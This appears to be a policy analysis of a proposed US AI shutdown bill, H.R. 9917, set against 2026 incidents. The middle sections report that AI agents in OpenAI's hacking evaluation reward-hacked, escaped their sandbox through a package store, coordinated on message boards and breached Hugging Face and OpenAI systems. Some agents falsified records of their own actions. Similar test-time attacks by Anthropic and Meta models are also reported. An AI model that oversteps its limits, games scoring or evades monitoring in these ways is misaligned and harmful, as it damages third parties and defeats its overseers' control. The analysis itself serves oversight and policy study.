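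OpenAI agreed to begin with about 20 partners. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI said publicly that it would prefer to release models differently. The government lifted the restrictions in early July, and DW reported that the general release would follow on 9 July.

A White House official denied that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" and said the company didn't need permission, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That may be legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen Commerce take a competitor's best models offline. Kessler connected that action to the voluntary process in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the process.

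### Rubio's cable and the reaction abroad

On 16 July Secretary of State Marco Rubio cabled diplomats talking points for rebutting the idea that the United States had a "kill switch" for technology used abroad, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. One point reads, "There is no government 'magic button'." Another is that pausing "narrow uses", or asking for 30 days of testing, is not a kill switch. Rubio did not name Anthropic. He also told diplomats to promote American AI as the best available and to describe building rival systems from scratch as a waste of resources.

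Rubio had a point about the technology, since the government could not stop Fable 5 directly and had to order Anthropic to do it. But the June order went well beyond narrow uses by barring every foreign national from two entire models. Foreign customers had reason to fear the government's legal power, regardless of who could switch the models off. A week after the cable, Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

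Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, told Reuters that the Americans held "a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies" and were willing to use it. His colleague Aura Salla said Europe could not keep relying on access that a foreign government could end overnight. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the episode to the 2008 financial crisis, and Austria suggested hosting Anthropic in Europe, according to The Next Web's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears* (2026).

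Cameron Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026), he recalls that President Obama reassured Americans that one programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. He thinks the Anthropic order made the same mistake of treating allies as adversaries, and that it undermined the Trump administration's own campaign to export American AI.

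William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that export controls in general offer no good choice. Strict controls encourage foreign buyers to find or develop alternatives, as happened with satellites and encryption, while loose ones let technology reach China and Russia.

### Did Washington have to improvise?

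On 18 June, more than a month before he introduced his bill, Lieu and three other House members (one Democrat and two Republicans) sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order. They asked what evidence Commerce had, whether other public models had the same capability, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and what would persuade them to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

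By August, Lieu had concluded that Washington "had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument". He wrote that officials had no defined thresholds for acting and no options between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects.

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, sets out the opposite view, that the order was "the system working as designed". Export controls have long covered software and technical knowledge. If officials think a foreign adversary might gain a dangerous capability, the cautious course is to stop the transfer and argue about the technical merits afterwards. Kessler, too, saw little need for new law, and told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

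Existing law was fast enough, since both models were offline within hours. Lieu also overstated the lack of intermediate options. Commerce restored selected users' access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, and the White House arranged a gradual release for GPT-5.6. But officials had to negotiate both arrangements case by case, and the second depended on OpenAI's agreement.

His complaint about thresholds is stronger, because even the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. After the episode, Anthropic began drafting a shared method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under it, a jailbreak's severity would depend on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Anthropic also wanted Congress to act, and in its statement of 12 June it supported a legal power to block unsafe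 releases, provided that the process was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

Export law is also limited to cases involving a foreign country or foreign national. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, including with the jailbreak. An order under Lieu's bill could stop a system for everyone, although a jailbreak reported by researchers might not meet the bill's conditions for one. Export law also does little when a model causes harm from inside its developer's own systems, with no customer involved, as OpenAI's models did in July.

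## July 2026: OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that developers share. On 16 July it announced that an intruder had spent the previous weekend inside some of the computers that run its service. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system had run the attack "end to end", taking many thousands of actions. The company didn't know who was behind the attack or which model the agents used, and had reported it to the police. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the breach one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

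On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. OpenAI first described the other, which did most of the damage, as an "even more capable pre-release model", then said a week later that it was a research prototype never intended for release.

### What the test measured

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. To see the model's full ability, OpenAI switches off the filters that normally block hacking.

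The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install software from a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. The store was connected to the internet.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. They included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026.

### From a missing file to Hugging Face

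The trouble began on 12 May, two months before the breach, when an agent in training needed a missing file and left a note in the package store asking other agents for it. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, but they could now exchange messages through the store, and by 26 May some had also used it to reach the internet.

OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report of 26 August that it had missed several chances to intervene. A team noticed both the messages and the internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board again, but OpenAI says the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, erasing the messages, and closed the route agents had used to gain administrator access. The leaders handling the incident still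 didn't realize that agents had been working together. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

By the next day agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main board by 13 July, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the research prototype and 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

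On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access keys exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July, agents got Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal data, and that afternoon they began running their own commands on them. By 12 July they had administrator-level access to parts of the company's computing clusters.

They ran code on 41 machines that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging. They also copied some private test data to public pages. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models and software that other developers download, which would probably have been the worst outcome because the damage could have spread to those developers. One agent submitted a change to the company's private code, but it never went into use.

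The agents also used an account on each of four other services, and took over an application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal, which gave them a base for the Hugging Face attack.

### How the attack ended

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably killed them, and that they had not simply used up their computing budgets. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort through security alerts, detected the intrusion, and on 13 July the company locked out the remaining agents.

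Hugging Face then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

OpenAI still did not know that it was responsible. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, its agents had turned to OpenAI's own network. A security alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July prompted an investigation, and staff began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later. During those hours, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

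On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them after its own breach, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

The full shutdown took longer:

- **19 July:** OpenAI begins stopping the active ExploitGym runs.
- **20 July:** It blocks the test from running at all and cuts off network access for its research sandboxes.
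- **23 July:** Staff report that all work using the prototype's model family has stopped, and OpenAI locks down the weights.
- **25 July:** OpenAI stops all training and inference related to the prototype, including models derived from it.
- **29 July:** Staff find another version from the same family and shut it down.

OpenAI owned the prototype, and shutting it down would have disrupted no customers, so it should have been easy to switch off. Finding every version still took ten days from the alert. A legal power to order a shutdown would not have helped during the attack, because Hugging Face didn't know whose models it was fighting and OpenAI didn't know that its models were attacking anyone.

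### Why the agents kept going

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. This can include cheating, a problem called reward hacking. In one example OpenAI found in the prototype's training, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into the testing system, copied the original and received a high reward. Agents tried to probe the limits of the test environment more often as that training went on.

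OpenAI had also trained the prototype to be persistent, and it let some agents work for days. An agent with an impossible task had no good way to give up, so it kept looking for other ways to get a passing score. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent were among the 198 that no model had solved. The agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold material about the test, which doesn't require any hostility towards the company.

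In July OpenAI said that the agents were after the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues to how their answers would be scored. Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had inferred from the paper describing ExploitGym that an automated scorer would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. OpenAI said they did it all "for no improvement on evaluation score".

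Still, one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and many others joined in despite recognising the problem. Another paused over the harm it might cause but continued after another agent posted "GO". A few refused to take part. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' sample expressed interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent did so successfully in small tests. Those that gave a reason said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff.

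The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them far too long to read. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators noticed no lying by the agents but say they can't rule it out. OpenAI didn't pay the investigators, but it could redact non-public information from what they published.

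An Anthropic experiment gives some independent support to the reward-hacking explanation. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that invited cheating, then placed it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. Before that training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of such behaviour.

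### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company has been moving risky tests into more isolated sandboxes and cutting their routes to the internet. It also says it is training models to stop safely when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

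The change closest to a kill switch is in OpenAI's monitoring. The company already had systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not run them on these tests. OpenAI now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. A severe alert pages staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also building tools to halt whole categories of tests at once, and eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown automatically.

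OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, since the company improved its monitors during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for. The 30-minute rule may matter more, because in June an alert reached the right people and they let the test continue.

OpenAI's ordinary product safeguards might also have helped. In later experiments, giving models the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses made them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

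### Anthropic and Meta find their own cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it announced that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, with the first break-in in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the tests involved an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

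In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. The model took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It carried out this attack in four runs, and in each it continued after identifying the system as real.

Mythos 5, one of the two models the Commerce Department had restricted in June, published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the target as real.

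Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. By 31 August it was describing them as both, saying that the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. The later description fits Opus 4.7 much better.

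The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident with Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access for a test. AISI detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

On 5 August, Meta became the third major AI company to disclose such a case (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). Its Muse Spark 1.1 model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems during a test. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). A source told Mann that the model also changed the company's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity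 Testing*). These changes could be worse than reading a few hundred database rows, or they could be trivial. Meta did not publicly identify the company, as Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) noted in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg.

### Lieu's account

In his 14 August op-ed, Lieu wrote that an OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox and broken into Hugging Face to get the answer key. "Escaped" is accurate because OpenAI's system got out through a previously unknown vulnerability, whereas Anthropic's and Meta's models had internet access because of configuration errors (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026).

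The "model" Lieu described was two models, running as hundreds of agents that shared their findings on a message board. OpenAI had mentioned a combination of models in July and revealed the message board at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Stopping one agent would have achieved little, because others could have continued from its notes.

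Lieu's mistake about the answer key is more forgivable, because he was repeating OpenAI's explanation from July. The evidence that the agents were mainly studying the scorer came out twelve days after his op-ed.

Lieu was correct when he said on CNBC that closed-weight models were already hacking other companies, as cases from three developers show. However, all of those cases occurred during testing, and his bill's definition of an incident excludes events during testing.

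## The bill's text: who is covered and what they must do

The drafters wrote the exclusion for testing before OpenAI knew that its agents had broken into another company. The House draft on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, but it is also labeled "Discussion Draft" and dated 25 June, before the attack took place. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) described the bill as arriving "just days after" OpenAI confirmed the attack, which is true only of its introduction.

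The June export order is a more likely origin, since Lieu was already questioning the Commerce Department about it. Some of the bill's ideas are older. Its heading refers to a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which is similar to the title of the 2023 paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, and the measures the bill lists closely resemble those in the paper. The official House record of H.R. 9917, as introduced on 23 July, gives the same long title as the draft.

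The new section, numbered 2220F, would instruct the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's Director, to issue a rule requiring companies to build an off switch. The emergency power does not depend on that rule, so DHS could order a shutdown from the day the bill became law, before any company had a legal duty to be able to carry one out.

### The computing threshold

A covered technology is an AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at the prevailing US cloud price, which the Secretary determines. That price applies regardless of what the company paid, even if it trained the model on its own chips.

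Cloud companies charge for AI chips by the hour. Rates vary with the provider, the chip and the length of the contract. Assuming $3 an hour for an H100, a widely rented Nvidia chip (or GPU), the threshold works out as:

$100 million ÷ $3 per hour ≈ 33.3 million GPU-hours

A cluster of 50,000 H100s would use that much in about four weeks. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a large training run might achieve 40 percent of the maximum, or 4 × 10^14. That gives:

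33.3 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 operations per second ≈ 4.8 × 10^25 operations

The result depends heavily on the price:

| Price per H100-hour | GPU-hours for $100 million | Operations at 40% of maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 50 million | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| $3 | 33 million | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| $4 | 25 million | 3.6 × 10^25 |

If computing costs $3 an hour, reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 1047 would cost about $208 million, so H.R. 9917 would cover models developed with about half as much computing.

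The bill leaves the Secretary to decide which chip to price and whether to use list prices or the discounted prices that large customers negotiate. It also doesn't specify whether to use prices from the time of development or current prices. If DHS used current prices and they fell, an unchanged model could stop being covered.

The word "developed" is also unclear. SB 1047 counted the computing used to train a model. Development could also include failed training runs, small experiments and the generation of training data, all of which can use a great deal of computing. A broad reading would cover more models and require companies to keep records of work that never went into the final product.

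The bill also has no rule for fine-tuned models. If a company spends $1 million adapting a model that cost $200 million to develop, DHS could count the whole $201 million or only the last $1 million. Counting only the last $1 million would leave out many products that are nearly as capable as the models they are built on. SB 1047 set a separate threshold for fine-tuned models.

### The three tests for a company

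A covered entity has to meet all of these conditions:

- It operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one.
- It makes that technology available to third parties through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from that technology in the previous calendar year.

A company is covered only if it exceeds both dollar thresholds, because the technology itself has to pass the computing test. Some reports join the thresholds with "or", which would also cover companies that earn a lot from small models. Tom's Hardware correctly reported that both apply, but it described the computing threshold as applying to a model's training, while the bill says "developed".

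The definition includes companies that operate a model they didn't develop. A software company that earned $500 million from a coding assistant would qualify even if the assistant ran on another company's model. The software company could cut off its own customers, but only the developer could stop inference if it also hosts the model. The bill doesn't specify how the two companies would divide the work.

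Counting affiliates stops a company from dividing its revenue among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. The bill counts only revenue from the covered technology, whereas California's SB 53 counts a company's total revenue. The federal bill would therefore not cover a retailer with $100 billion in sales and a little-used chatbot.

The reference to the previous calendar year creates a problem for new models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it earned nothing from the model in 2025. If DHS treated each model as a separate technology, revenue from Fable 5 could not make Anthropic a covered entity until January 2027. Models are often most dangerous when they are new, because developers and users have had the least time to discover what they can do.

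DHS could get around this in two ways. It could treat a family of models, or a service such as ChatGPT, as one AI system. It could also rely on the duties clause, which refers to "a covered technology of such covered entity". That wording suggests that once a company qualifies through one product, it has to be able to stop its other covered systems too. This is probably the better reading, since the alternative would exempt nearly every new release for months.

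OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main business is selling access to frontier models, should meet every test. Google probably would too, through its Gemini models, and Microsoft and Amazon could qualify by selling services that run on their own or other developers' models. Meta's status is less clear because it offers its assistant for free and earns most of its money from advertising, and the bill doesn't specify how much advertising revenue comes "from" a model that helps keep people on the site. Whether Elon Musk's xAI qualifies would depend on its revenue from the Grok models.

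The definition is not limited to American companies, so a Chinese developer with enough revenue could qualify. However, DHS would struggle to enforce a rule against a company with no American offices or assets.

### What falls outside

A company that used its models only for its own work would not be a covered entity, however powerful they were, because it would not be making them available to others. The bill is less clear about a company that also sells other models. If the duties apply to every covered technology of a covered entity, OpenAI would have to be able to shut down the unreleased prototype from the Hugging Face attack, provided its development passed the computing threshold. The prototype would be exempt if the duties apply only to the product that earned the revenue. Adding the words "whether or not released" to the bill could settle this.

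The bill would also not cover a developer that published its weights and sold no service based on them, because it would not earn the required revenue. Another company that hosted the same model could be covered if it earned enough. Putting the duty on the host is sensible, since the host controls the computers and can stop them. But the bill would leave out copies that people run themselves and copies on hosting services with less than $500 million in revenue.

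The bill separately exempts any entity that operates a covered technology, or provides it to others, "for personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only". The exemption has little effect at the current thresholds, because hardly any university or hobbyist earns $500 million from an AI system. It would matter more if DHS lowered the revenue threshold, since the Secretary could not remove the exemption by rule.

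A company could charge for a chatbot or show advertisements in it, limit its terms to personal use, and argue that the word "personal" made it exempt. Companies that also sell to businesses could not make this argument. DHS could reply that Congress meant personal projects rather than consumer products, but the bill doesn't make that distinction.

There is no exemption for models that companies supply to the armed forces or intelligence agencies.

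### Redrawing the definitions by rule

All of these boundaries could be temporary. Within 90 days of enactment, and every year after that, the Secretary "shall update by rule" the definitions of covered entity and covered technology. The Secretary would have to consider:

- whether the cost of complying would unduly burden small businesses;
- the need to cover companies that could advance AI capabilities in national security, including cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities;
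- what covered technologies can do, how companies deploy them and how they make the weights available;
- any other factor the Secretary considers relevant.

The bill sets no upper or lower limit on the changes. DHS could halve the revenue threshold, or replace the computing threshold with a test of what a model can do. It could also raise both figures until the bill covered only one or two companies. The reference to small businesses makes little sense with a $500 million revenue threshold, which suggests the drafters expected DHS might lower it. The reference to weights gives DHS a reason to consider open models.

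This power partly addresses Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047's thresholds, because DHS could add small but dangerous models without waiting for Congress. But a future administration that disliked the law could use the same clause to narrow it until it covered almost nothing, and companies would have to plan for a scope that might change every year.

A court might object to a very large change to the definition. Since 2024 the Supreme Court has required judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, but it has also recognised that Congress can tell an agency to define a term. The bill does that expressly, which puts DHS in a fairly strong position. A company could still argue that to "update" a definition means only to adjust it, and that dropping the revenue requirement altogether goes too far.

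The annual review covers only those two terms. The meanings of covered incident, loss-of-control scenario and red-teaming would stay fixed until Congress amended the law.

### Four required capabilities

DHS's rule would have to require each covered entity to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop inference of a covered technology;
- terminate users' access to it;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk;
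- shut the technology down.

These correspond to the layers at which a company can stop a hosted model. The bill doesn't define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference. Shutting down presumably involves something more, such as stopping training or unloading the weights from the chips. Unlike SB 1047, the bill doesn't limit this to models the developer controls, so DHS would have to decide whether a developer must be able to stop copies that a cloud partner runs.

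The power to suspend particular users is broad. The risk can be a covered incident or a violation of any law or of the company's own terms of service. "Use pattern" could describe thousands of people who have done nothing wrong, such as everyone who asks a model to look for flaws in a certain kind of software. The clause requires companies to be able to suspend users whom the Secretary identifies, but it doesn't say they must do so whenever the Secretary asks. Outside an emergency order, the bill gives DHS no clear power to force a suspension.

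The bill sets no time limit for shutting a system down, although Nextgov/FCW reported that companies would have to ensure their systems "can be immediately powered off". A company could comply with a procedure that takes a week, unless DHS sets a deadline in its rule. The bill also doesn't mention an inventory of running models, which would have helped OpenAI more than another off switch during the ten days it spent finding every version of its prototype.

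The bill also doesn't require companies to practise a shutdown, and it has no equivalent of SB 1047's annual audits. DHS has to verify a shutdown after ordering one. Before that, it could use its general power to demand documents and investigate, but it doesn't have to. If DHS tried to add drills and audits through the rule, a company could argue that Congress listed what the rule must require and left those out.

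### Throttling, fallbacks and voluntary standards

Throttling is not among the bill's four required capabilities, although the summary from Congressman Ted Lieu's office lists the ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system as a requirement. Throttling is one of the graduated measures that the Secretary must consider including in the rule but could reject.

The measures are to match the severity and immediacy of the risk:

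- **Throttling:** slowing inference, limiting users' access or reducing the computing power available to the system.
- **Disabling a capability:** for example, switching off an agent's ability to run code.
- **Suspension:** taking the system out of service, presumably for a limited time.
- **Shutdown.**
- **Fallback:** moving operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version.

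Anthropic's new safeguards for Fable 5 combined two of these by blocking certain requests and having an older model answer them instead. A company with only the four required capabilities would have had to either suspend particular users or withdraw the model.

Of the measures, the fallback would help customers most, but the bill doesn't specify who should pay for it or test it. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, much as SB 1047 required developers to do.

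The graduated framework would apply when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of a covered incident, whereas DHS could issue an emergency order only after determining that an incident had already occurred. If DHS adopted the framework, companies would need the means to respond to warning signs, but the bill does not explicitly require them to use those means. DHS could also decide how much of the framework to adopt.

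Within 180 days of enactment, CISA would publish voluntary standards for shutting down covered technologies. The compulsory rule is due in half that time, so companies would have to maintain a shutdown capability for three months without official guidance on how to do it well. CISA could avoid this gap by publishing both together. Companies the rule doesn't cover, such as a small hosting service, could also adopt the standards.

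### Incident reports and confidentiality

A covered entity would have to report a covered incident to the Secretary within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The bill doesn't specify what the report must contain or require updates as the company learns more. DHS could probably do both in its rule.

A 15-day reporting deadline is slow for a system meant to support emergency orders. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. If the reporting duty had applied and the 15 days had started then, the report would have been due on 3 August, five days after OpenAI shut down the last version of the prototype. DHS could act earlier if it learned of an incident from a victim or the press, but the bill wouldn't have required Hugging Face to report the attack, because the company didn't operate the models.

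According to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the House referred Moran's reporting bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee, so two committees are considering bills that would impose overlapping duties on the same companies.

The bill would exempt nonpublic information in a company's submissions from the federal Freedom of Information Act and from state, local and tribal open-records laws. The exemption should make companies more willing to describe a weakness that attackers could exploit. It would also prevent researchers and other developers from seeing most reports, which they could learn from. The bill doesn't require DHS to publish even an anonymous summary, and it requires a report to Congress only after an emergency order. If companies had reported the summer's incidents only through this system, the public might never have heard of them.

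H.R. 9917 lacks two protections found in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which will require companies in sectors such as energy and health care to tell CISA about serious cyberattacks. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) explain in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that, besides keeping reports confidential, CIRCIA lets companies keep legal privilege over the information they report and bars regulators from bringing enforcement actions based on a report's contents. Under H.R. 9917, a company reporting that its off switch had failed could be giving DHS the evidence for a fine, which gives its lawyers a reason to read the definition of an incident narrowly.

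### The 30-day cure and state law

A company would not violate the law if it corrected a "de minimis" (trivial) violation within 30 days of discovering it. The same grace period would apply to "a technical defect that results in a violation", and the bill doesn't say the defect has to be trivial.

The clause is harmless if "technical defect" means only a paperwork error, but the term's ordinary meaning includes broken software. A company whose shutdown system failed during an emergency could argue that the failure was a technical defect, repair it within 30 days and escape any penalty. A court might reject that argument because of the context. Congress could settle the question by limiting the clause to defects that don't impair the ability to stop a system. The current wording also gives companies a reason not to test their switches, because the 30 days don't begin until someone discovers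 the fault.

The bill has no preemption clause. Apart from the open-records exemption, it neither displaces state AI laws nor expressly protects them. A company would generally have to follow both federal and state rules, unless obeying both was impossible or the state rule obstructed the federal one. California could therefore still require faster shutdowns or independent checks. In practice, the federal law would set minimum requirements, though stating this in the bill would prevent some lawsuits.

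Companies might also have to file both federal and state reports. H.R. 9917 has no equivalent of SB 53's 24-hour alert for imminent danger, so DHS might have to add one before California would accept federal reports in place of state ones.

### Can CISA write the rules in 90 days?

CISA would have to issue two rules in the first 90 days and revisit both every year. One would update the definitions, and the other would set the shutdown and reporting duties. Its work on CIRCIA suggests it would miss the 90-day deadline.

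Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022. The law gave CISA two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA published its proposal in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule reached the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there in November. So far, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

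Fein and colleagues point out that White House review alone can take up to 90 days, which is all the time H.R. 9917 allows. Agencies normally also have to publish a proposal and consider public comments. CISA received hundreds of comments on CIRCIA, and one of the main disputes was over who should count as a "covered entity", a term the kill switch bill would require CISA to update.

CIRCIA is a much bigger job, however, because its rule will apply to companies across 16 sectors and the law left CISA to write most of the definitions. H.R. 9917 supplies working definitions and would begin with perhaps half a dozen companies. A small group of experienced lawyers and engineers could draft a useful rule in three months if the White House wanted it quickly.

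CISA may have trouble assembling that group. *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the agency lost about a third of its staff during the first year of Trump's second term. Utility Dive counted at least 998 people who quit, lost their jobs or moved elsewhere, including 65 forced to transfer to other agencies. In January Madhu Gottumukkala, then the acting director, told the House, "we have the staff that we need." In late June Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin called the agency "about half-staffed" and promised to fill about 600 jobs.

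The kill switch bill gives CISA new work but authorises no money for it. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that Trump's budget proposal for the next year would cut as much as $707 million and up to 766 more jobs from the agency.

About 250 recruits meant to rebuild CISA's core teams were waiting for security clearances in September, according to Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*. Smalley lists the hiring priorities as operations, cybersecurity, infrastructure security, emergency communications and regional field staff. Some of the recruits might understand AI agents well, but CISA is hiring them for other work. Starks (2026), in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*, reported that three senior House Democrats want CISA to assess what skills it still has. The agency has begun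 a yearlong review of its capabilities, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*.

The bill would have the Secretary act through CISA's Director at almost every step. CISA had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director when Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, chief information security officer of the data analytics company Palantir, in November (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*). At his Senate hearing on 19 November, LoSapio gave only general answers about rebuilding the agency, according to Geller (2026), in *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*.

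Expertise may be a harder problem for CISA than staff numbers. The agency knows how to protect networks and respond to intrusions, which would help it judge an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but it has less experience testing frontier models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says much of the government's technical knowledge is in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested Fable 5's safeguards. On 11 June, two days after Anthropic released Mythos 5, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reported that officials were still considering whether to give CISA access to Anthropic's Mythos technology to scan federal networks.

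Under Trump's executive order of 2 June, CISA is to work with the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA) on a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, according to the think tank IAPS. But the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under the order, as Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) explains. CISA has no comparable experience of deciding which models a law should cover.

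Even the tasks in that order worried some specialists. IANS Research's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026) quotes Lisa Perdelwitz, a faculty member at the advisory firm, asking whether CISA has enough capacity left to build programmes that are "operationally effective rather than simply administratively complete".

With a 90-day deadline, CISA would probably write a rule that is formally complete but adds little to the statute. It could copy the four capabilities and the reporting duty from the bill, leave the definitions almost unchanged, and postpone the graduated framework to the first annual update. It might also skip the usual comment period by claiming good cause, although courts don't always accept a tight deadline as good cause. A better rule would need people from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The bill requires DHS to consult the Commerce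 Secretary before issuing an emergency order but not when writing the rules, so the two departments would have to agree to involve them.

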